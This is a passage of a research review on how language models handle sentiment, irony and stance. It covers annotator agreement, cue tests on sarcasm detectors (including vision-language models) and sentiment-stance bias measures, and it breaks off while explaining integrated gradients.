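The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 was roughly as good as people at labelling sentiment but had trouble detecting sarcasm. AIMultiple, an industry analysis site, later tested ten models, including GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 82–91% on irony detection but only 72–75% on labelling texts as positive, negative or neutral. Irony was the easier task for these models, although the two scores come from separate tests with different sets of labels.

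Neither score shows how well the models label the sentiment of ironic text. If 5% of the sentiment test were ironic, a model could score 75% overall by mislabeling every ironic text and getting 78.9% of the others right, or by getting every ironic text and 73.7% of the others right.

Researchers who study prompts often separate sentiment classification from irony detection in the same way. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one prompt to classify a text as negative or positive and another to detect ironic or sarcastic elements. Shroff lists a dataset with both sarcasm and polarity labels as future work.

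It is therefore unclear how often current language models get the polarity of ironic posts right. They probably misclassify fewer of these posts than a bag-of-words model does, since their irony scores show that they can usually detect irony when asked to. The scores don't show whether they use this ability when asked only for the sentiment.

### How far people agree on the correct label

The ten models' sentiment scores fall within three points of each other, which suggests that the labels may be part of the problem. A classifier makes an error when its answer differs from the label people chose, but people often choose different labels for the same text.

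Weigle (2026), in *Nobody Truly Agrees on Sentiment*, measured this on 100 tweets. Six people labelled them, as did three dedicated sentiment tools (TextBlob, VADER and a RoBERTa model trained on tweets) and three language models from 2025 (Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama-4-Maverick). The study used Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two raters that corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

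Here pₒ is the share of texts on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa is a related measure for more than two raters.

The six people's agreement was only "fair", which usually means a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40. The RoBERTa model matched the human labels best. The language models matched them less closely but agreed well with one another. Agreement rose when Weigle reduced the three labels to two, such as negative and not negative, so part of the disagreement was about where to draw the line between neutral and the other labels.

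*A Battle of Opinions* (2025), a blog post by Himarsha Jayanetti, gives more detailed figures for what appear to be the same tweets, raters and dedicated tools. The tweets mention a part of Khayelitsha, a South African township, and the researchers collected them to study how safe residents felt. Fleiss' kappa for the six human raters was 0.385, and the kappas for pairs of raters ranged from 0.20 to 0.58. The RoBERTa model's kappa was 0.72 with one rater and 0.37 with another, so an analyst who treated the second rater's labels as correct would count more "errors" in the same predictions. The model's kappa with the majority vote of all six was 0.73, but a majority vote can hide real ambiguity, and most raters may have missed the irony in an ironic tweet.

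These figures come from only 100 tweets, which were not selected for irony, and other collections give different results. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), people who rated comments for sentiment, insults and hate speech agreed much more closely on sentiment, scoring 0.779 on Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. *Human Agreement and Return Association Are Not Interchangeable Criteria* (2026) compared sentiment tools on 400 messages that one person had labelled. Claude Haiku, a small language model, had a kappa of 0.741, and a RoBERTa model trained on tweets had 0.449, the reverse of their order in Weigle's study.

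Some researchers have checked whether classifiers err on the texts that people disagree about. Rashid (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis in Pregnancy-Related Weight Discussions*, asked two experts to label Reddit posts and then settle their differences. The experts initially agreed on 59.0% of the posts, and the kappa of 0.344 implies that they would have agreed on 37.5% by chance. Gemini 3 Flash made 52 errors on 150 test posts, 29 of them on posts the experts had disagreed about. If about 41% of the test posts were disputed, as in the whole set, the model was wrong on roughly 47% of the disputed posts and 26% of the others. Disagreement accounts for some of the errors, but the other 23 were on posts that both experts had independently labeled the same way.

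Irony probably contributes to disagreement among annotators as well as to classifier errors. In *Evaluating Cultural Reasoning and Robustness in LLMs for Spanish Political Discourse* (2026), three annotators all chose the same sentiment label for 849 of 1,354 posts (62.7%). The share was 67% on X and 48% on YouTube. The researchers mention irony, implied stance and the habits of each platform as possible reasons. Testing a classifier only on posts with full agreement gives cleaner labels but is likely to exclude many ironic posts, especially subtle ones.

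### Causes assigned after the fact

Even with reliable labels, the analyst has to infer the cause of each mistake from the text. Suppose a classifier labels the airport post positive. The words "great" and "love" may have outweighed everything else. Or the model may have given those words reasonable weight but failed to represent that a Friday night at an airport is unpleasant. Or its training data may have included many cheerful holiday posts about airports. An analyst would file the post under "sarcasm" in all three cases, although affect words are the main cause only in the first.

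How people label the data also affects which causes of error analysts find. *Love, Joy, Anger, Sadness, Fear, and Surprise* (2020) reports an error analysis of sentiment tools on four datasets of text written by software developers. One type of error accounted for 61% and 89% of the mistakes in the two datasets whose annotators had not followed an established model of emotion, and for 7% and 12% in the other two. The share of errors attributed to irony could vary as widely between datasets.

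Language models can now do the sorting, but they tend to find a cause when asked for one. Shroff took 700 restaurant and service reviews on which RoBERTa had low confidence and asked two language models to explain what made them unclear. Qwen3.5 found sarcasm, negation, hedging or conflicting polarity in 99.3% of them, and Gemma4 in 83.4%. The two models agreed on whether such a signal was present in 83.0% of cases, which Shroff reads as support for the explanations. But at these rates they would agree on about 82.9% of the reviews by chance, so the kappa is close to zero. Shroff did not report how often the models found these signals in reviews that RoBERTa had classified confidently, many of which may also contain a negation or a mixed opinion.

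## Cue tests on sarcasm detectors

Training or prompting a system to detect sarcasm may reduce sentiment errors on sarcastic text. Such a detector can still rely on surface features, but it will make different mistakes. For example, if it has learned that sarcastic people often write "love" or "lol", it may flag sincere enthusiasm as sarcasm.

Researchers use cue tests to look for shortcuts in sarcasm detectors. They add or remove a surface feature in a way that should not change whether the text is sarcastic, then count how many of the detector's answers change. These tests show that detectors learn new shortcuts, although few of the cues tested so far have been affect words.

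### Clashing polarity as a feature

The best-known cue is a clash between positive and negative words, or between positive words and an unpleasant situation. In *RAM-SD*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace this cue to the "love being ignored" pattern that Riloff and colleagues described. Engineers at the time of Riloff and colleagues' work also hand-coded interjections, exclamation marks and hashtags as cues in their detectors.

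Hantsch and Chkroun (2022), in *connotation_clashers at SemEval-2022 Task 6*, added sentiment information to two detectors for the competition based on iSarcasmEval, to help them detect clashes like the one between "love" and "ill" in "I love how ill i became last night". They trained one detector, a neural network, on film reviews labelled positive or negative before training it on sarcastic tweets. The other detector used counts of words and short phrases, to which they added the output of an existing sentiment classifier, in six grades from "very positive" to "very negative". The F-score fell for both, from 0.202 to 0.168 for the neural network and from 0.274 to 0.272 for the other detector.

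This result provides little evidence about the clash itself, because both methods gave each tweet a single sentiment score. A tweet containing "love" and "ill" got one overall positive or negative score, which hid the contrast between the two words. Hantsch and Chkroun suggest scoring the parts of a sentence separately.

*World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (2025) describes a system that does calculate the clash. It rates a text's literal evaluation of a situation and the evaluation people would normally expect, both from −1 to 1, and subtracts the second from the first. With invented ratings of 0.8 for the wording of the airport post and −0.6 for a Friday night delay, the difference is 1.4 and the signs are opposite. But a plane spotter who sincerely loves spending Friday night at the airport could get the same score. The researchers treat a large difference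 only as a possible sign of sarcasm, since exaggeration, humour and deception can also produce one.

Sincere mixed feelings also cause false alarms. "I love my new job but I hate the commute" contains strong positive and negative words but is not sarcastic. In Barnes and colleagues' collection of hard sentences, such sentences outnumbered the sarcastic and ironic ones by about three to one.

Gao, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Sarc7*, tested the effect of prompting a model to look for emotional clashes. They had language models sort lines of television dialogue into seven types of sarcasm or "not sarcasm". With one prompt, the model first named the emotion of the conversation, then the emotion of the line, and then looked for a mismatch. Compared with an ordinary step-by-step prompt, this improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on six of the seven types, for example from 33% to 50% on deadpan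 sarcasm. But its accuracy on lines without sarcasm fell from 91.2% to 66.4%, meaning it mislabelled almost four times as many of them as sarcastic.

One of the non-sarcastic lines was a friendly insult, "Like you, you big liar!" All the models labeled it obnoxious sarcasm. With the emotion prompt, the line was classified as disgust, although the exchange was playful.

Detectors can also mistake plain anger for sarcasm. Liu, Zhang and Song (2023), in *A Quantum Probability Driven Framework for Joint Multi-Modal Sarcasm, Sentiment and Emotion*, trained a model to predict sarcasm, sentiment and emotion together from television dialogue. The model sometimes confused strongly negative or angry lines with sarcastic ones. More often, it missed sarcasm that contained a few positive words, apparently because it had first classified the line as positive. It also missed the sarcasm in "Just the latest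 copy of Applied Particle Physics quarterly", which contains no affect word and so no clash of polarity. Liu and colleagues present these as typical errors but don't count them.

### Intended and accidental clashes

A detector that responds to every clash should also be fooled by accidental ones. Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh (2026), in *PragMatch*, tested this in vision-language models, which take a picture and a text as input. They collected 1,000 pictures from sarcastic Twitter posts and gave each picture three captions:

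- The sarcastic caption came from the original post.
- The literal caption was a one-sentence description of the picture by Gemma 3, a language model.
- The mismatched caption was a literal description of a different picture that looked similar.

The researchers found the mismatched captions by using one program to retrieve the five most similar-looking pictures and another to choose one whose content was only loosely related. Both sarcastic and mismatched captions conflict with the picture, but only the sarcastic writer intended the conflict.

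The researchers asked each model whether the caption was sarcastic with respect to the image and allowed only "yes" or "no" answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each type of caption. The last column gives the percentage of images for which the model got both the sarcastic and the mismatched caption right. Guessing would give 25%.

| Model | Sarcastic | Mismatched | Literal | Sarcastic and mismatched |
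|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 7.7 | 98.0 | 94.4 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 13.9 | 99.3 | 84.8 | 13.4 |
| Idefics2-8B | 10.4 | 96.7 | 39.2 | 10.2 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 62.5 | 85.9 | 43.1 | 50.6 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 78.9 | 70.1 | 73.3 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 86.6 | 86.3 | 83.2 | 73.9 |
| People (400 captions) | 71.5 | 100.0 | 93.5 | 71.5 |

The first three models were almost always right about mismatched captions, but only because they rarely labeled either those or the sarcastic captions as sarcastic. LLaVA labeled 57% of the plain descriptions as sarcastic. Qwen3-VL-32B, the largest of the six, did about as well as the human annotators on the paired measure. The study tested only openly available models and none of the leading commercial ones.

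The columns are hard to compare because the captions also differ in style. People wrote the sarcastic ones and software wrote the others. A BERT classifier given only the captions separated the two kinds with 99.6% accuracy. Three of the first four models in the table did better on the paired measure without the picture. InternVL2.5, for example, rose from 7.4% to 47.1%. This advantage did not carry over consistently to captions from two other sources.

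### Adding and removing cues

Editing a caption avoids this problem, since the picture and the rest of the text stay the same. Mukhametsharip and colleagues used three families of cues:

- Lexical cues were the words "lol", "haha", "lmao", "ironic", "smh", "wow" and "great".
- Style cues were hashtags, capital letters, dots, repeated exclamation marks, and the placeholder that replaces a user's name in the data. The placeholder appeared in 37.6% of the sarcastic captions and distinguished them from the mismatched ones better than any other term.
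- Image-text cues were claims about writing in the picture, such as "Visible text in the image says: 'Yeah, right.'" The researchers added the claim to the caption and left the picture unchanged.

They inserted each family into the 1,000 mismatched captions, where the correct answer remains "not sarcastic". Three annotators checked 150 of the edited captions and judged, by majority vote, that the original label still applied to 94% of them. The next table gives the models' accuracy on the mismatched captions before and after the edits.

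| Model | Unedited | Lexical | Style | Image text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 98.0 | 91.0 | 94.7 | 89.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 99.3 | 78.9 | 88.3 | 76.1 |
| Idefics2-8B | 96.7 | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.3 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 85.9 | 40.4 | 50.7 | 9.4 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 70.1 | 11.9 | 80.9 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 86.3 | 23.9 | 84.2 | 63.5 |

Qwen3-VL-32B, the most capable model, had distinguished intended from accidental clashes about as well as people did, yet the lexical cues made it label 76% of the mismatched captions sarcastic. InternVL2.5 and Idefics2 changed their answers much less, but this isn't evidence that they understood sarcasm, because they had also answered "no" to about nine in ten sarcastic captions.

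The large effects of image-text cues need a different explanation from the effects of "lol". A picture containing the words "Yeah, right" could well be sarcastic, so a model that treats the added claim that the picture contains those words as true has new evidence of sarcasm. Its mistake is failing to check the claim against the picture.

The researchers also removed cues from the sarcastic captions that contained them. Style cues appeared in 638 captions and image-text cues in 506, but lexical cues appeared in only 19, so a single caption changes the lexical result by about five percentage points. Removing style or image-text cues had little effect on the models that recognised most of the sarcasm. LLaVA's accuracy fell from 90.2% on captions with cues to 85.9% without the style cues and 84.0% without the image-text cues. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 87.4%, 86.4% and 86.0%. The three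 models that recognised little sarcasm lost about a quarter to a half of their few correct answers.

A cue was often enough for the stronger models to label a text sarcastic, but it was seldom necessary. Real sarcastic captions usually contain other evidence, including the general style of a tweet. The inserted cues may also have influenced the models more than they would in ordinary posts, because "lol" stands out at the end of a formal description.

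The results provide much less evidence about affect words, because "great" and "wow" are the only ones among the lexical cues, and the figures combine them with words such as "ironic", which almost names the answer. The drop of 62 percentage points for Qwen3-VL-32B could come mostly from "ironic" and "lol". A direct test would insert "great", "love" or "awful" into sincere texts, insert a neutral word such as "today" into the same texts, and compare how many answers change. The study also did not test swear words, polarity clashes within a caption, or the removal of affect words from sarcasm that depends on them.

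### Hashtags

Hashtags could easily become a shortcut, since researchers built many sarcasm datasets by searching for #sarcasm. *Commander-GPT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports, based on a few case studies, that some prompted language models are biased towards treating hashtags as signs of sarcasm. In one case, a system misclassified a sarcastic New Year post that contained "#partyhard" and "#nihilistmemes". In another, the researchers' own system missed the sarcasm in a post tagged "#womensmarch", perhaps because it treated the political hashtag as a sign of sincerity.

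In both cases, the systems missed the sarcasm. A model that treated every hashtag as a sign of sarcasm would have classified both posts correctly. The examples may show that hashtags influence the answer, but they don't support a bias in the direction the researchers describe, and the researchers don't report how often it happens.

Mukhametsharip and colleagues tested style cues that mix hashtags with capitals and punctuation, so their results don't isolate the effect of hashtags. The cues lowered LLaVA's accuracy by 35 percentage points and Qwen3-VL-32B's by only two, while Phi-3.5-vision became more accurate. The influence of hashtags probably varies widely between models too.

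### Expressive voices

The problem also occurs in speech, where tone of voice as well as words can convey strong feeling. In *When Models Hear What They Expect*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave two Qwen models transcripts of English sitcoms and Chinese stand-up comedy, with and without the recordings. Adding the recordings increased the larger model's false alarms by 9.8% of all samples in English and 8.6% in Chinese. The paper's detailed figures show that the recordings also reduced the sarcasm this model missed, by 7.5% of samples in English and 9.7% in Chinese, so they mainly made it more likely to answer "sarcastic". The researchers nevertheless conclude that audio did not improve true detections.

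The sincere recordings that the models mistook for sarcasm tended to have a high pitch and irregular pauses, although the sarcastic English lines had a lower average pitch than the sincere ones. To test whether these features caused the errors, Chen and colleagues raised the pitch by 8.8% and lengthened the pauses in sincere recordings that the models had classified correctly. The models then labeled 34–61% of the English recordings and 19–41% of the Chinese ones sarcastic. The same edits changed 5–17% of the answers from Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

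### Asking about the speaker's intention

A prompt about what the speaker means might help detectors that rely too much on surface cues, but just telling a model to reason step by step does not always help. *RAM-SD* reports that this instruction lowered GPT-4o's average accuracy on four sarcasm datasets from 68.7% to 59.4%.

*Pragmatic Metacognitive Prompting Improves LLM Performance on Sarcasm Detection* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2024) used more specific questions. The model first summarises the conversation and repeats the statement. It then analyses what the statement implies and presupposes, what the speaker wants to achieve, whether the tone is positive or negative, whether the speaker is pretending, and how the literal and implied meanings differ. In a second step, it reviews this analysis and classifies the statement as sarcastic or not.

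On the tweets from Van Hee and colleagues' competition, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 64.0% to 86.7%, and on television dialogue from 67.2% to 79.4%. Other models benefited less consistently. LLaMA-3-8B improved from 49.4% to 78.2% on the tweets but fell from 54.6% to 53.5% on the dialogue. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 75.1% to 81.5% on the tweets but fell from 74.8% to 72.6% on the dialogue. Claude's gain on the tweets is much smaller when the sarcastic and sincere classes count equally, since the average of their F-scores rose only from 75.1 to 76.7. Lee and colleagues took the comparison figures from an earlier paper, so differences in how the two groups ran the models may explain part of the changes.

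In *Nek Minit*, Singh, Srirag and Joshi (2025) adapted the prompt for 150 sarcastic texts each in Australian, Indian and American English. The accuracy of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model rose from 70% to 94% on the Australian texts, from 59% to 91% on the Indian texts, and from 97% to 100% on the American texts. The model could also answer that more context was needed, which counted as an error. On the Indian texts, such answers fell from 43 to 13, while wrong answers of "not sarcastic" fell from 18 to 1. Much of the improvement therefore came from the model giving a definite answer more often.

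Singh and colleagues used only sarcastic texts because they were mainly studying how well models explain sarcasm. A model that called all 450 texts sarcastic would therefore have scored 100%, and the results can't show whether the prompt also causes false alarms.

Mukhametsharip and colleagues' results suggest that this is a real risk. They also tried a five-step prompt in which the model described the picture and the caption, explained their combined meaning, and stated the author's intended message before answering. With this prompt, five of the six models recognised more of the sarcastic captions but also called more of the mismatched captions sarcastic. Qwen3-VL-32B wrongly called 86% of the mismatched captions sarcastic, up from 14%. The prompt is simpler than Lee and colleagues' prompt, so the results may not apply to both.

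The five-step prompt made the models worse at distinguishing sarcastic captions from mismatched ones, as well as more likely to answer "yes". The researchers measured how often a random sarcastic caption received a higher sarcasm score than a random mismatched one, which doesn't depend on the cutoff between "yes" and "no". This rate fell for all six models under the five-step prompt, and Qwen3-VL-32B's fell from 93.5% to 73.0%.

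A cue sometimes decided the answer even when the model wrote out the intended meaning. With the five-step prompt, Qwen2.5-VL described the humorous contrast in a picture of a businessman relaxing on a beach, yet answered that the caption was not sarcastic. When the researchers added "lol", it answered "sarcastic". Overall, however, added cues made Qwen2.5-VL less likely to answer "sarcastic" for mismatched captions when it used this prompt.

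## Stance detection: accuracy compared across positive and negative texts

Affect words can mislead a classifier even when the writer is sincere. In one tweet, an angry supporter of Donald Trump calls attacks on him "stupid" and ends with "#Dems can't win with hollow attempts to bash #Trump". A language model labelled the tweet as against Trump and cited the derogatory words in its explanation. *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives this as an example of a model mistaking sentiment for stance.

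The anger in this tweet is about Trump's opponents. Negative wording can also describe a target the writer supports, as in Song and colleagues' example, "The policy is harsh but necessary", or an event, as in "I am sad that Hillary lost this presidential race" (Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models*). Some emotional texts take no side. Under the labelling rules in *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), a request is neutral if the user calls the immigration debate "exhausting" and just wants it explained.

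### How well sentiment predicts stance in the data

Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, tested how well sentiment alone predicts stance. They had people label 4,163 tweets for stance towards one of five targets, such as Hillary Clinton or atheism, and separately for sentiment. They then predicted stance from the human sentiment labels. For each target, they treated positive tweets as favourable and negative ones as opposed, or the reverse, whichever worked better. This method's average F-score across "favour" and "against" was 57.2. A simple classifier that used short sequences of words and letters scored 69.0, and adding features from sentiment lexicons lowered its score to 66.8.

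Researchers often call this dataset Sem16. The version that Li and colleagues used also includes tweets about Trump. The table gives the percentage of its tweets with each combination of labels.

| Stance | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour | 10.0 | 2.0 | 12.8 |
| Neither | 7.5 | 3.0 | 15.3 |
| Against | 13.8 | 1.5 | 34.2 |

More than half of the supportive tweets in Sem16 are negative. The rule "positive means favour, negative means against, neutral means neither" would be right on 47% of the tweets, while always answering "against" would be right on 49%. The rule gives no advantage on Sem16, so a model that follows it there probably learned it elsewhere.

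The link between sentiment and stance is stronger in some other datasets. In *tWT–WT*, Kaushal, Saha and Ganguly (2021) used a sentiment model to score tweets about company mergers from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Tweets suggesting that a merger would go ahead, labelled "support", averaged 0.237, while refuting tweets averaged 0.657 and the two other classes were close to 0.5. This is surprising because "approves" was typical of supporting tweets, and "blocked" and "sues" of refuting ones. The sentiment model was trained on film reviews and may have scored business news inaccurately, or the two figures may be swapped in the paper. In a dataset about rumours, the link was in the expected direction, with 75% of the tweets that denied a rumour scoring below 0.1.

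Kaushal and colleagues also trained a version of BERT to predict stance without giving it the target. On the merger tweets, it had an F-score of 0.72, the same as a version that received the target and close to the human score of 0.74. On Sem16, its accuracy was 70.8%, compared with 73.8% for the version with the target. The models could predict stance without the target because very few tweets appeared with two targets and a different stance towards each. One exception is "Aetna-Humana Deal still Probable, Anthem-Cigna Unlikely", which supports one merger and refutes the other.

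To break the link, the researchers added a negated version of each merger as a new target. A tweet that supports "the merger will happen" refutes "the merger will not happen", so the same wording now appeared with both labels. They also paired tweets with mergers they didn't mention and labelled these pairs "unrelated". The F-score fell to 0.26 for the model without the target, barely above the 0.22 for random guessing, and to 0.51 for the model with the target. The drop to 0.26 confirms that the old dataset let models ignore the target, but it doesn't show whether they had relied on sentiment or on words such as "blocked". The drop to 0.51 may partly reflect trouble with negated targets, which are rare in ordinary stance detection.

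### Comparing recall within each sentiment group

Li and colleagues tested whether sentiment affects language models that had not been trained on these datasets. They divided each test set into positive, neutral and negative texts. Within each group they calculated the recall for every stance, which is the share of texts with that stance that the model labels correctly. If a model treats positive wording as support, it should correctly label most of the supportive texts in the positive group but mislabel many of the opposing ones.

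Their measure, Bias-SSC (for "sentiment-stance spurious correlations"), is based on how unequal these recalls are. For a group with K stance labels and recalls r₁ to r_K, whose mean is r̄, the standard deviation is:

RStd = √( ((r₁ − r̄)² + … + (r_K − r̄)²) / K )

Suppose a model's recall on positive texts is 0.9 for "favour", 0.5 for "neutral" and 0.4 for "against". The mean is 0.6, and the differences from it are 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2. The squares of these differences average about 0.047, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, about 0.216, or 21.6 on the paper's scale. Bias-SSC averages this standard deviation over the three sentiment groups, so a model would score 0 if its recall were the same for all three stances within each group.

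The researchers tested two now-outdated models, Meta's LLaMA-2-70b-chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Besides Sem16, they used P-Stance, a set of tweets about Joe Biden, Bernie Sanders and Trump, and VAST, which has English texts on hundreds of topics. They tried three prompts: a plain description of the task, the same description with four worked examples with reasoning, and a description that warned the model against judging by emotion alone.

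| Model and prompt | Sem16 | P-Stance | VAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, plain | 17.80 | 23.36 | 16.87 |
| LLaMA-2, worked examples | 27.52 | 22.81 | 22.55 |
| LLaMA-2, warning | 19.24 | 24.86 | 19.63 |
| GPT-3.5, plain | 27.13 | 23.72 | 28.70 |
| GPT-3.5, worked examples | 18.08 | 22.75 | 16.32 |
| GPT-3.5, warning | 23.75 | 23.48 | 30.53 |

Worked examples reduced the bias of GPT-3.5 on Sem16 and VAST but increased that of LLaMA-2. The warning raised LLaMA-2's bias score on all three datasets and had mixed effects on GPT-3.5's. Lower bias didn't always come with higher accuracy. On Sem16, the warning raised both LLaMA-2's Bias-SSC and its F-score, which went from 60.1 to 63.6. It lowered GPT-3.5's Bias-SSC but also slightly lowered its F-score.

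The P-Stance figures are easier to interpret because the dataset has only two stances, and the standard deviation of two numbers is half the difference between them. With the plain prompt, GPT-3.5 had an RStd of 33.8 on positive tweets, which implies a gap of about 68 percentage points between its recalls for "favour" and "against". On negative tweets, the gap was about 28 points. The researchers also compared each group's recalls with those for the whole dataset and found that the models tended to answer "favour" too often on positive texts and "against" too often on negative ones.

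### Other explanations for the gap

Bias-SSC does not show which stance a model favours in each sentiment group. If a model's recall were 0.9 for "against", 0.5 for "neutral" and 0.4 for "favour" in all three groups, its score would again be 21.6, although sentiment would make no difference to its answers. Such a general preference is plausible. In *SICI*, Niu and Zhang (2026) found that when several language models misclassified Sem16 tweets whose stance was fairly easy to infer, they mostly answered "against", which the paper describes as a tendency to treat opinionated posts as opposition.

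Neutral texts give a rough check on the researchers' explanation that sentiment causes the differences, since affect words should have little influence there. On Sem16, LLaMA-2's recalls were about as uneven on neutral tweets (23.7) as on positive ones (22.2), and much more uneven than on negative ones (7.6). GPT-3.5 was similarly uneven in all three groups, with scores between 25 and 29. Neutral tweets make up only 6.4% of Sem16 but count for a third of the average. Sentiment seems to explain the results on VAST better, where LLaMA-2 scored 5.8 on neutral texts, 14.6 on negative ones and 30.2 on positive ones.

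A model can score about equally across stances and still perform poorly. On the Sem16 tweets about atheism, GPT-3.5 with the plain prompt had an RStd of only 5.8 but an F-score of 27.5, so it was about equally bad at identifying every stance. Across 97 comparisons, Li and colleagues found a correlation of −0.40 between Bias-SSC and the F-score, which they take as evidence that the bias harms performance. But both measures depend on recall, so some correlation would arise anyway.

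Uneven numbers of each stance are a less likely cause, because recall is calculated separately for each label. The researchers checked this by drawing Sem16 samples with the same number of texts for each stance in every sentiment group. GPT-3.5 scored 27.34 on these samples, almost the same as the original 27.13.

But balanced samples don't remove differences in difficulty. The tweet "Jeb Bush is the only sane candidate in this republican lineup" is positive, and readers can infer that it opposes Trump only if they know the two men were rivals. Mohammad and colleagues found that 27% of the opposing tweets in their data expressed an opinion about something other than the target, compared with 5% of the supportive ones. Their classifier scored 75.0 on tweets with an opinion about the target and 43.0 on tweets with an opinion about something else. Positive tweets against a target probably include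 many of these indirect ones, so a model could misclassify them because it lacks background knowledge, even if it gives no special weight to positive words. A fairer test would compare positive and negative tweets that have the same stance and the same object of opinion, and Sem16 has the labels for this.

The sentiment groups also depend on who labelled them. For Sem16, people judged whether the speaker used positive or negative language, but Mohammad and colleagues counted sarcasm and mockery as negative. A sarcastic tweet full of praise therefore belongs to the negative group, so the groups don't exactly match how positive or negative the words are. P-Stance and VAST had no sentiment labels, so Li and colleagues used GPT-4 to add them. If GPT-4 sometimes labelled a tweet positive because the tweet showed that its writer backed Biden, the sentiment labels would partly reflect stance. The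 large gap on positive P-Stance tweets would then be hard to interpret, because the opposing tweets left in that group would be unusual.

### Correcting the model's answers

Since prompts did not reliably help, Li and colleagues trained a second, much smaller model to correct the large model's answers, a method they call FACTUAL. The large model labels a text and writes out its reasoning. The smaller model, a RoBERTa model they call the calibration network, then reads the text, the target, the label and the reasoning, and gives its own label. It trains on texts with known stances, so it can learn when to overrule the large model. The method also works for commercial models whose internals are inaccessible.

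The researchers added two kinds of counterfactual text to the training data, both written by GPT-3.5:

- Texts with a new tone express the same stance in different words and emotions, and keep the original label. They should teach the network that a change of mood doesn't change the stance.
- Texts with a new stance change as little as possible to reverse the writer's position, and get the opposite label.

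Three evaluators checked 500 samples and judged that about 91% of the first kind and 89% of the second followed the instructions. The next table compares the large models' own answers, given after worked examples, with the corrected ones. VAST's test topics did not appear in the training data.

| Dataset and model | Bias-SSC before | Bias-SSC after | F-score before | F-score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
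| Sem16, LLaMA-2 | 27.52 | 9.61 | 67.96 | 73.82 |
| Sem16, GPT-3.5 | 18.08 | 11.31 | 73.32 | 76.16 |
| P-Stance, LLaMA-2 | 22.81 | 17.15 | 80.77 | 84.99 |
| P-Stance, GPT-3.5 | 22.75 | 16.00 | 80.88 | 84.20 |
| VAST, LLaMA-2 | 22.55 | 19.89 | 67.28 | 79.62 |
| VAST, GPT-3.5 | 16.32 | 13.25 | 70.14 | 79.98 |

The F-scores rose in all six cases. The fall in bias on VAST is less convincing for LLaMA-2, which had a lower score of 16.87 with the plain prompt and no correction. (One of the paper's tables puts this figure at 23.87, but the scores for the three sentiment groups average 16.87.)

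Much of the reduction in bias on Sem16 came from ordinary training. A calibration network trained without counterfactual texts achieved about two thirds of the full reduction for LLaMA-2 and three quarters for GPT-3.5. But its F-score with GPT-3.5 was 70.39, lower than GPT-3.5's score without correction, so the counterfactual texts mattered for accuracy.

The counterfactual texts affected bias less consistently. For GPT-3.5 on VAST, the network had a Bias-SSC of 17.27 without them and 13.25 with both kinds. The score rose to 22.25 with only the new-tone texts and to 26.48 with only the new-stance texts. If training on the new-tone texts simply made the network ignore tone, adding them alone should have lowered the score.

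### Newer models

Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 provide only indirect evidence about whether newer models still confuse sentiment with stance. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (2025) examined bias in several language models, but only bias related to social groups. Scores from different papers are also hard to compare because, as *A Systematic Comparison of Prompting and Multi-Agent Methods* (2026) points out, researchers use different models, metrics and parts of the datasets.

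Niu and Zhang studied what makes stance difficult to detect for models up to GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o-mini rate each text on seven scales, including how far its sentiment differed from its stance. Whether the text mentioned the target was the strongest predictor of difficulty. Accuracy on Sem16 was 91% when the text named the target directly and 61% at the other end of that scale. The mismatch between sentiment and stance was a weaker predictor, and leaving it out slightly improved the combined difficulty score. This suggests that sentiment is not the main source of errors, although GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the mismatch may have been unreliable, for example on ironic tweets.

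They also tried to improve GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the hardest Sem16 tweets with extra reasoning, retrieved Wikipedia articles and debates between several copies of a model. None did better than the plain prompt's 58.3%. Many of these methods mainly made the model choose one label more often, which may also explain why the prompts in the earlier study had inconsistent effects on Bias-SSC.

Li, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, tested GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 with extended reasoning turned off. Their F-scores on VAST were 78.1 and 74.5, compared with 49.9 for GPT-3.5 with a plain prompt in the 2024 study. The paper's counts of each type of error on 2,584 Chinese conversations are more useful evidence, because a model that took angry support for opposition would confuse "favour" with "against". GPT-5.6 did this in only 35 of its 655 errors, Claude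 Sonnet 5 in 101 of 710, and the cheaper Qwen3.8-Flash in 462 of 1,173.

The strongest models therefore rarely mistook support for opposition in these conversations. But the researchers did not split the results by sentiment, and emotional wording could also lead a model to assign a stance to a message that has none. In another 319 errors, GPT-5.6 confused "against" and "neutral", and some of these could involve angry messages that take no side.

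## Importance scores and small edits: measuring the effect of single words

Comparing a classifier's accuracy on positive and negative texts can show that sentiment affects its answers, but not which words are responsible. Researchers identify these words mainly by calculating how much each word contributed to a prediction or by editing the text to see whether the prediction changes.

### How an importance score works

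Integrated gradients, a method introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), divides a prediction among the words of a text. It starts from a baseline, which is a neutral input such as a text with every word blanked out, and moves towards the real text in small steps. At each step it measures how sensitive the prediction is to each input. The score of an input is its average sensitivity multiplied by how far it has moved from the baseline:

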